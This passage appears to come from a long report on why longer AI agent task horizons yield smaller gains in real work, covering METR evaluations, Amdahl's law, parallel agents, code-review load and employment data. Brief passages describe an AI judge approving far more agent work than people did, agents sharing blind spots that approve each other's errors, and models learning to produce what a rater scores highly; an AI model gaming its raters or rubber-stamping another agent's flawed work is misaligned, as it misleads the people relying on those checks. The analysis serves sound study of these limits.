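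A team of agents can also catch its own mistakes. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, and a second agent checks every step before the next begins. If the second agent notices 80% of the failures and the first agent gets another try at those, the chance that all ten steps go right rises from 60% to 89%. If the second agent notices only 20% of the failures, the chance rises to just 66%.

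How well agents check each other is therefore crucial, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR's original tasks provide no evidence on this because none of them involves other agents. In the mid-2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent critiqued each agent's work, but nobody knows how much the critic contributed to the higher scores.

In the same round, though, the automated judge, itself a frontier agent, accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Agents that share blind spots will approve each other's mistakes, and adding more of them won't help much. If two checkers each miss one failure in ten, together they miss one in 100 when their errors are independent, but still one in ten when they miss the same failures.

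Firms can get around some of this by using different models or by having programs check whatever has a definite answer. That works for matching invoices and reconciling accounts, but not for deciding which departures from the budget management needs to hear about, because the hard part there is knowing what a good answer looks like.

### Why training may leave judgment behind

Judgment means choosing goals and assessing quality where feedback is slow, costly or disputed. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, which works best when feedback is quick and reliable. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones.

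A bank reconciliation suits this kind of training because a program can score thousands of attempts by checking whether the difference is zero. A program can't score an estimate of unbilled costs until the invoices arrive the next month. The decision to tell management about a small overspend may never get a clear score, since two sensible managers could disagree about it. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, cites choosing a new research direction as another task that is hard to train AI to do this way.

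Developers can have people or another model rate such work, but the model being trained then learns to produce what the rater scores highly. For example, a rater who looked only at GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture would have given the work a high score despite the crude 3D model behind it.

The pattern of progress partly fits this explanation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that showed faster progress mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have focused their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration even though it also scores answers automatically, so the difference has more to do with what developers train for than with how easily results can be checked. Epoch AI also had only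 about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, too little to detect a change reliably.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' estimated success rates inside OpenAI were 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Ease of checking alone would lead one to expect the highest rate for software work. However, communication tasks may be shorter, or their flaws harder to see. TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

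### METR's two tests of judgment

The extended evaluation that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 included tests aimed at this gap. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The task is hard because a design can be clear and technically sound but still measure something unimportant, or something a model could fake. METR is unusually well qualified to spot these flaws, since designing such evaluations is its main work.

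Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results make sense if the bar is a minimum standard and usefulness is a higher one, just as a job applicant's work sample can be good enough to pass without containing anything the employer would want to use.

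On that reading, models improved noticeably over the year but still hadn't saved METR any work. For delegation, usefulness matters more. If the chance of a useful design, $p$, is close to zero, then $p(t)\,t$ is too, and delegating isn't worth any time spent on briefing and checking. An employer might reasonably care more about the grade, because a model that has just passed a minimum standard could produce something useful fairly soon. It also matters what share of human-designed evaluations METR's staff would call useful. If experienced researchers also discard most of their own ideas, the models' failure is less damning.

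In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The model only has to recognize quality, not produce anything new, as a manager does when reviewing an agent's report. Philosophy has no agreed answer key, so such a test has to rely on human opinion at some point. A low score could mean that a model misses the flaws in an argument, or that it weighs them differently from the people who set the standard. Agents need to judge quality in order to supervise other agents, so the result is also discouraging for firms that hope to have agents check everything.

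### Is the gap closing?

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and thinks understanding these abilities will take much more work. In his view, rapid progress on checkable tasks doesn't establish how close models are to doing open-ended ones.

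On the opposing view, models are behind on judgment but are improving at it about as fast as at other skills, so the gap only means a delay. METR's 2025 horizon study gives this view some support, because models were improving about as fast on the messier half of its tasks as on the cleaner half. Witkin emphasizes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. But success rates on real work that looked low in early 2025 could look quite different after two years of progress.

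METR's grades for evaluation design don't show whether judgment is improving as fast as performance on checkable tasks, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no units. Suppose models have a 16-hour horizon on checkable tasks and a two-hour horizon on tasks that require judgment. If both double every four months, they will reach 128 and 16 hours in a year, and the first will still be eight times as long as the second. If the judgment horizon doubles every eight months instead, it will reach 5.7 hours, and the ratio will grow to about 23. Either rate is enough to move a model from clearly failing some task to barely passing it within the year.

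Naam's argument that agents are falling further behind doesn't show whether judgment in particular is holding models back either, because it relies on OpenAI's assigned research tasks, which require both judgment and ordinary engineering. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because grading them requires experts, who cost much more than a grading program and may change their standards as models improve.

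### Is judgment a separate ability?

People usually learn judgment from experience. A programmer who gets feedback every ten minutes could learn from more than 10,000 attempts in a working year, while a researcher whose projects take six months learns from two. Judgment might then just be skill at tasks with slow feedback, rather than a separate ability. If so, an agent with a long enough horizon could acquire it by following projects to the end and learning from the results.

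However, how long a task takes people doesn't seem to fully explain where models fail. METR's June progress report describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which agents recreate complex programs in a different language without seeing the source code. Agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. Sketching an idea for a new evaluation probably takes an expert much less time, but the models' ideas were no use to METR. This could be because an agent recreating a program can test its work along the way, while the quality of an evaluation may not become clear for months.

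The expert's sketch also draws on years of earlier evaluations, which a task horizon doesn't count. Including that experience in the task's length would make every skilled task long, and the horizon could no longer predict which tasks agents will manage.

A better test would keep human time fixed and vary only the feedback. The accountant's estimates of unbilled costs are a good candidate. The accountant waits a month to learn how accurate an estimate was, but a developer could take thousands of old closes, show a model only what the accountant knew at the time, and score its estimates within seconds against the invoices that arrived later. If a model trained this way became as good at these estimates as it is at checkable tasks that take people equally long, slow feedback would have been the problem.

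The test would also have to show whether the model had become better at deciding which departures from the budget to report, a choice for which later invoices provide no feedback. If it had, judgment would look like a general skill that models can learn wherever feedback is available and then use elsewhere. If it hadn't, developers would have to find feedback for each kind of judgment separately, and the kinds on which experts disagree would improve last. Comparing many models would also help. If models with the same horizon on checkable tasks differed widely at designing evaluations, and those that designed better ones were also better at scoring philosophical arguments, that would be good evidence of a separate ability that the horizon doesn't measure.

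## Steps that must wait for each other and for the world

Agents usually complete tasks much faster than people do (METR, 2026). But a project also includes time when nobody can work on it, so an agent that works ten times faster doesn't finish the project in a tenth of the time. For example, if an accountant has to wait a month for the invoices that show how accurate her estimates were, an agent that makes the same estimates in two minutes has to wait just as long.

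### Amdahl's law

The formula for this comes from computing. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents.

Suppose a project takes $T$ days, and an agent does a share $s$ of it $k$ times faster. That share now takes $sT/k$ days, and the rest still takes $(1-s)T$. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up:

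$$\frac{T}{(1-s)T + sT/k} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

For example, a 20-day project might consist of 12 days of work and 8 days of waiting, so $s$ is 0.6.

| Agent's speed ($k$) | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 |

Once the agent works ten times faster than a person, making it infinitely fast would save only another 1.2 days, while halving the waiting time would save four.

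The effect is stronger when the agent does a smaller part of the project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a chip project that spends a fifth of its time writing the design code. Writing that code 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. The one-fifth share is assumed, not measured from real chip projects.

The formula also assumes that steps happen one after another, and *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that real workflows are not like that. If the 12 days of work and the 8 days of waiting could start together, the project would take only 12 days without an agent. An agent that did the work ten times faster would cut the project to 8 days, a speed-up of just 1.5 times, because the waiting would now take longer than the work. A project's length depends on its longest chain of serial dependencies, meaning steps that can't begin until another has finished.

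Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes, but not how many a firm can finish in a year. A person who fills her waiting time with other projects can complete one every 12 working days. An agent ten times faster can complete one every 1.2 days, though each still takes 9.2 days from start to finish. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues similarly, using Gustafson's law (a 1988 reply to Amdahl), that people can use extra capacity to take on more routine problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. The gain is tenfold only if the projects don't delay each other while they wait, and projects that need the same reviewer will form a queue.

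Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to $s$ and $k$. Amdahl's law assumes that extra work can't replace any of the waiting. In practice it sometimes can, as when better data analysis lets a laboratory run fewer experiments.

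### Waiting for physical processes and machines

A project may have to wait for a physical process, a machine, another person or information that doesn't exist yet. Agents can shorten some of these waits by running several branches of the work at once, simulating a process, or choosing tests well enough to need fewer.

Suppose a biologist tests six ways of growing a cell culture, and each test takes a week. If she can plan them all in advance, she can run them side by side and finish in one week instead of six. If each test depends on the result of the last, more agents won't help, but an agent that found the answer in three tests would save three weeks. Either way, each test still takes a week. An accurate simulation could replace the tests, but someone would first have to check it against many real cultures.

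The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time faster design can save. Moderna settled on the design within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, so an AI system that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved only those few days. US regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later, in December, after a trial with about 30,000 participants. Enrolling so many people shortened the wait for enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. However, it couldn't shorten the four weeks between the two doses or the roughly two months of follow-up that regulators wanted.

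Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that more powerful AI might make clinical trials more productive, but says AI can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Similarly, builders can make wall panels in a factory while the foundations set, but they can't put up the walls until the foundations are strong enough.

Waits for machines are often easier to shorten. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept its own sample from run to run, so it could tell when a change had broken something. The samples differed between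 agents, so together they still covered all the files.

Training an AI model is harder to speed up, because each round of adjustments starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of an experiment. A company that can get more chips can run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. Researchers can also try an idea on a small model first, but it may not work on a large one. Anthropic reports that one method its agents developed did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

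### Waiting for other people

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests engineers merged per month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

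| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The 564 developers who were active for at least three months were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, but that figure includes changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues removed those changes by comparing developers within the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, their main estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case.

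The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

Output rose, but individual changes did not get through sooner. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that humans reviewed with comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to decision. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all merged changes rose and then fell, but they fell only because more changes bypassed this kind of review. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to decision than the same author's other changes of similar size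 in the same month.

Skipping reviews may have done little harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. If much of the earlier review was unnecessary, the company removed a wait with almost no loss of quality. But these measures would miss flaws that cause trouble only a year later. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

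Other evidence also suggests that people review less as agents write more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-written pull requests in general, the median gap in review rates was only about eight percentage points, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The habits of a few heavy users may therefore explain much of the difference.

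It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. But He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, only longer delays and slightly more comments.

Anthropic also calls human code review a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to its code, and the company estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds to human review. In the delegation rule, a firm that instead replaces human review with such a tool cuts the time spent checking, $C$, but may raise $m$, the chance that a bad result gets through.

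Better agents could get human approval in fewer rounds by predicting a reviewer's objections and addressing them beforehand. But sending a manager ten requests at once doesn't help if she can read only one at a time. Customers also decide when it suits them, and the law sets some dates.

### Waiting for information that does not exist yet

The same company provides an example of information that nobody could have had earlier. In one analysis, He and colleagues tracked how AI's effect on a developer's output changed with time since adoption. Output was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Someone looking at the six-month result could reasonably have concluded that the gain was leveling off.

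More agents couldn't have analyzed the nine-month data any sooner. Starting with more developers would have made the estimates more precise, but they wouldn't have reached their ninth month any earlier. The company could have looked for another firm that had adopted the tools earlier, if one existed. A simulation would have had to predict how people would learn to use the tools and how good the next models would be. Even with the data, He and colleagues can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

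Better forecasts can still help people act before the answer arrives. The accountant closes the books with an estimate instead of waiting for every invoice, and a more accurate estimate means fewer corrections the next month. Whether a firm can act early depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the firm can reverse the decision.

### A thousand agents for a day

Using more agents cannot always make up for serial dependencies. A thousand agents working for a day supply the same 1,000 agent-days of labor as one agent working for a thousand days. If the job is to translate 1,000 separate texts that each take a day, the thousand agents produce the same results 999 days sooner. But if the job is a chain of 1,000 one-day steps, they can complete only the first step on the first day. Labor done one step after another is called serial, and labor done at the same time is called parallel.

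Carlini's compiler project showed this difference. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini divided the task with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. This required a reliable compiler to compare against, and research into something new is unlikely to have an equivalent.

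*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of agents exploring the web in parallel did 9.2% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step limited the next, every kind of team tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The teams had a fixed computing budget, so each additional agent left less for the others. A firm that bought more computing power for each new agent might see smaller losses.

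Coordination takes effort too. Ten agents that all communicate with each other form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because there are more pairs to coordinate. Not every pair has to communicate, though. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that a team's efficiency doesn't change in proportion to its size, but that more structured communication can limit the overhead.

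### How quickly the returns to more agents diminish

Economists often summarize all this in one number, $\lambda$:

$$\text{effective labor} = N^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

$N$ is the number of people or agents working at the same time, and one worker counts as one unit. At $\lambda = 0.7$, doubling the team raises effective labor by 62%, and a thousand agents do as much in a day as one agent would in 126 days. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the figures are 32% and 16 days. Growth models such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) use this form for research labor.

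The evidence for any particular value of $\lambda$ is weak. People who forecast AI progress have used values from about 0.4 to 0.7, based largely on intuition. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts how fast AI could improve its own software. One reader objected that its estimate of $\lambda$ had no justification, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

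Economic history doesn't settle the matter, because it is hard to tell diminishing returns to parallel labor from the growing difficulty of new ideas. A standard model combines the two. If $A$ is the level of technology and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}/A$ is the growth rate of technology and $c$ is a constant. With steady growth, $N^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must rise at the same rate, so technology grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of $\beta = 3.1$ for the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015, which assumes $\lambda = 1$. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, so the model gives technological growth of about 1.4% a year. But $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.55$ give exactly the same answer.

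If the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, technology would at first advance 100 times faster in the version with $\lambda = 1$, but only ten times faster in the version with $\lambda = 0.5$. Automated research could bring such a jump, and we can't tell from the long-run averages which version is right.

$\lambda$ also doesn't have to be the same for teams of every size. If it is 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve as much as a hundred would if they worked 2.5 times faster, which seems reasonable. But they also achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times faster, which is harder to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, so $\lambda$ would fall as the population grew.

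Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, objects to the formula for a different reason. With any $\lambda$ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort anyone can use at once. The ceiling rises as tools for dividing and combining work improve. Carlini's method of testing the kernel in parts is a small example of such a tool.

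Agents may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, which could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But current copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

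He also proposes an experiment to measure the effect directly. Researchers would give teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and compare their progress from the same starting point over a fixed period. This would help separate the effect of team size from the growing difficulty of the problem. The results would apply only to that kind of problem, and problems that a program can score are probably easier than most to divide among team members.

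### Calendar months and working months

A project may also take months but contain very little work, because most of that time is spent waiting. METR's task horizons count human working time, so a one-month horizon means 167 working hours, not 30 calendar days. Three invented projects illustrate the difference. The last column applies the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 16-hour horizon.

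| Project | Elapsed time | Human time | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| An architect obtains a building permit | 4 months | 12 hours | 57% |
| A programmer rewrites an old program | 1 month | 167 hours | 9% |
| Five people prepare a product launch | 1 month | 835 hours | 2% |

The permit takes four months but only 12 hours of work, and 12-hour tasks are already within AI agents' time horizon. Counting the four months as full-time work would wrongly make it a 668-hour task, which the horizon would take almost two years to reach at four months per doubling. But even an agent that did the 12 hours of work in a few minutes would get the permit only a day or two sooner, because the rest of the four months is waiting.

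The product launch has the opposite problem, since one calendar month contains five people's work. The curve may not apply to it at all, because METR describes the horizon in terms of serial human labor and the five people work in parallel. METR also warns that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, which its own tasks don't. None of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a human, so METR couldn't say whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would give a person.

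Even getting the permit may be harder for an agent than a 12-hour task in METR's suite. METR generally asks its human testers to finish as quickly as possible, whereas the architect works for an hour, waits three weeks for a letter and then has to remember why she drew the staircase as she did. An agent would need to keep its notes in order, notice the letter and check whether the client had changed the plans in the meantime. These demands grow as the wait gets longer, even if the hours of work stay the same.

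## What has happened to output and employment so far

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the longest 50% task horizon grew from about one hour to about 16 hours. If unwritten knowledge, coordination and waiting keep firms from using much of that increase, output and employment should have changed far less than horizons. Software is a good place to check this, because developers started using agents early and much of what they produce is public.

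### Much more code, somewhat more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant platform for storing and sharing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Developers delegate whole tasks to autonomous agents, which return a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) for them to check.

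The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier, because many developers from the adopter's own year were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the average change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
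| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% | no estimate | about 30% |

The rows run from raw code to something people can install, and the gains mostly shrink on the way down.

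The 180% increase in commits is the sum of three estimates, and the one for autocomplete comes from people who adopted it in 2022. Demirer and colleagues also average percentage changes across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more, so total commits rose by less than the average suggests.

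People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To gauge this effect, the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription, but developers who adopted Docker, a program for packaging software, made 23% more commits. Even if busy projects explained all of that 23%, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain.

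The estimate for releases is less certain because it covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Among them, Claude Code users released an estimated 29% more, while the estimated changes for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and publish the code AI writes. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort. In their fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing changed at the later stages. Supervised agents have already raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with some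 later stages.

App stores show a similar pattern. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. But each month's new apps together drew no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or whether users have no more attention to give. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use and improvements to existing apps, and a lot of agents' work may go into these.

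In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which describes their dataset, puts the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6%. Their work first appeared in June 2025, too early to capture much use of agents.

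### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's chart of the bureau's data, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows that the share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. Much of the increase came after early May, since the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% from December to early May. Some of the increase may come from a change in the question's wording, which Kent Applied marks on its chart. These figures can't be compared with those from 2023 because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

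The share of firms using AI rose by about two fifths over a period in which task horizons would have grown about sixfold if they doubled every four months. Firms' plans also show little sign of a sudden jump in AI use. According to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

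Other measures of AI adoption are higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. Willison (2026) calculates from the bureau's October data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI (*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025.

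However, none of these figures measures how much work firms delegate to AI. A firm counts as a user whether an agent closes its books or someone asked a chatbot to reword an advertisement. Goldman Sachs asked more detailed questions in an August 2026 survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training program. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% had not changed their workforce because of AI, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some.

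PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes another survey of small firms, in which 44% called AI's financial effect positive and 27% had seen no effect so far. Six in ten users said they produced more without adding staff. Owners may overestimate such gains, as the developers in METR's first experiment did, but whether a firm hired someone is easier to remember than how much time it saved. Firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire as to have laid someone off.

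### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms adjust mostly by not hiring, people looking for their first jobs should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

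Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

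The shortfall comes from weaker hiring, since young people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. It is largest in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it for help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT's release, though they have since lost far more than they gained in the boom. Exposed workers are also more likely to have a college degree. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education roughly halves this difference, to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of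 error that includes zero.

The adjustment for education may be too strong, because it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment is right to remove that effect, which has a cause separate from AI.

Remote work is a rival explanation, because firms may be reluctant to take on beginners who rarely meet the colleagues they should learn from. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work substantially weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs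 that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and bookkeeping clerk. Remote work therefore can't explain the whole gap in the payroll data, but its apparent importance differs between the two datasets.

The gap may also be unusually large at ADP's clients. In ADP's payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, and the interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

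Even if AI caused the entire gap, agents with long horizons can't have started it. According to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, other researchers' evidence of weaker hiring of young exposed workers also begins in 2022. On METR's trend, the best models' horizons were only minutes long then. The gap's growth has also slowed. It widened by almost half a point a month up to July 2025, when it stood at 15%, and by a little over a third of a point a month in the following 11 months. Chatbots and autocomplete could explain that pattern as well as agents could, although hiring may respond to new capabilities with a delay.

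### Delayed effects or poor conversion

One reading of these numbers is that agents can already do much more work than firms give them, so most of the effect is still to come. Faster, Please! takes this view and blames companies' lack of trust. On the other reading, a task horizon measures something that converts poorly into labor, and firms will gain much less than horizons suggest even when they use agents fully. Both readings predict few job losses so far, so the lack of widespread displacement can't decide between them. They differ on other observations:

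| Observation | If the effect is delayed | If horizons convert poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get real jobs in a test | They mostly succeed | They often fail |
| Developers have used agents for months | They finish much more software | They write much more code but finish little more software |
| People use the same model for longer | Gains keep growing | Gains level off |
| New firms organize around agents | They need far fewer people | They need slightly fewer people |

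The low acceptance rates for agents' work on freelance projects support the second reading, as does the modest rise in releases half a year after developers adopted supervised agents. But a release often depends on colleagues and procedures that haven't changed, so those developers may still be far from using agents fully.

The gain in commits from autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout the period, did not grow with practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain declined and then stabilized while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the growth. That counts against the idea that people mainly need time to learn the tools, and it means that better models do increase people's output, at least as measured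 by commits.

There is less evidence on new firms, and it leans toward the view that AI's effects are delayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early studies in which startups built around AI seem to have smaller, more senior teams. If such firms grow quickly, payroll data from a fixed set of established companies will miss part of the change.

The evidence for poor conversion is also somewhat old. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted agents by December 2025, before Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. If longer horizons help agents with the later stages of software production, releases should have risen faster in 2026, and the same method could detect that increase.

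Both readings can be partly right, and which matters more depends on how many people already use the tools. Suppose a third of developers use them and each publishes 30% more releases, so total releases rise by 10%. If everyone adopted the tools, the increase would be 30%. If adoption stayed at a third but each user's releases rose by 180%, as much as their commits, it would be 60%. In this example, slow adoption would hold back more output than poor conversion of commits into releases only if fewer than one in six developers used the tools. Many software teams are probably past that point, but a profession in which hardly anyone delegates work to agents could still gain more from wider adoption.

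## The argument that long-horizon autonomy is the key to automating AI research

AI companies may get more out of longer task horizons than other employers do. They build the agents, they can use new models before anyone else, and their researchers already do most of their work in code. If agents could take over the research that produces better agents, horizons themselves might start to grow faster. The usual argument that this will happen soon has five premises:

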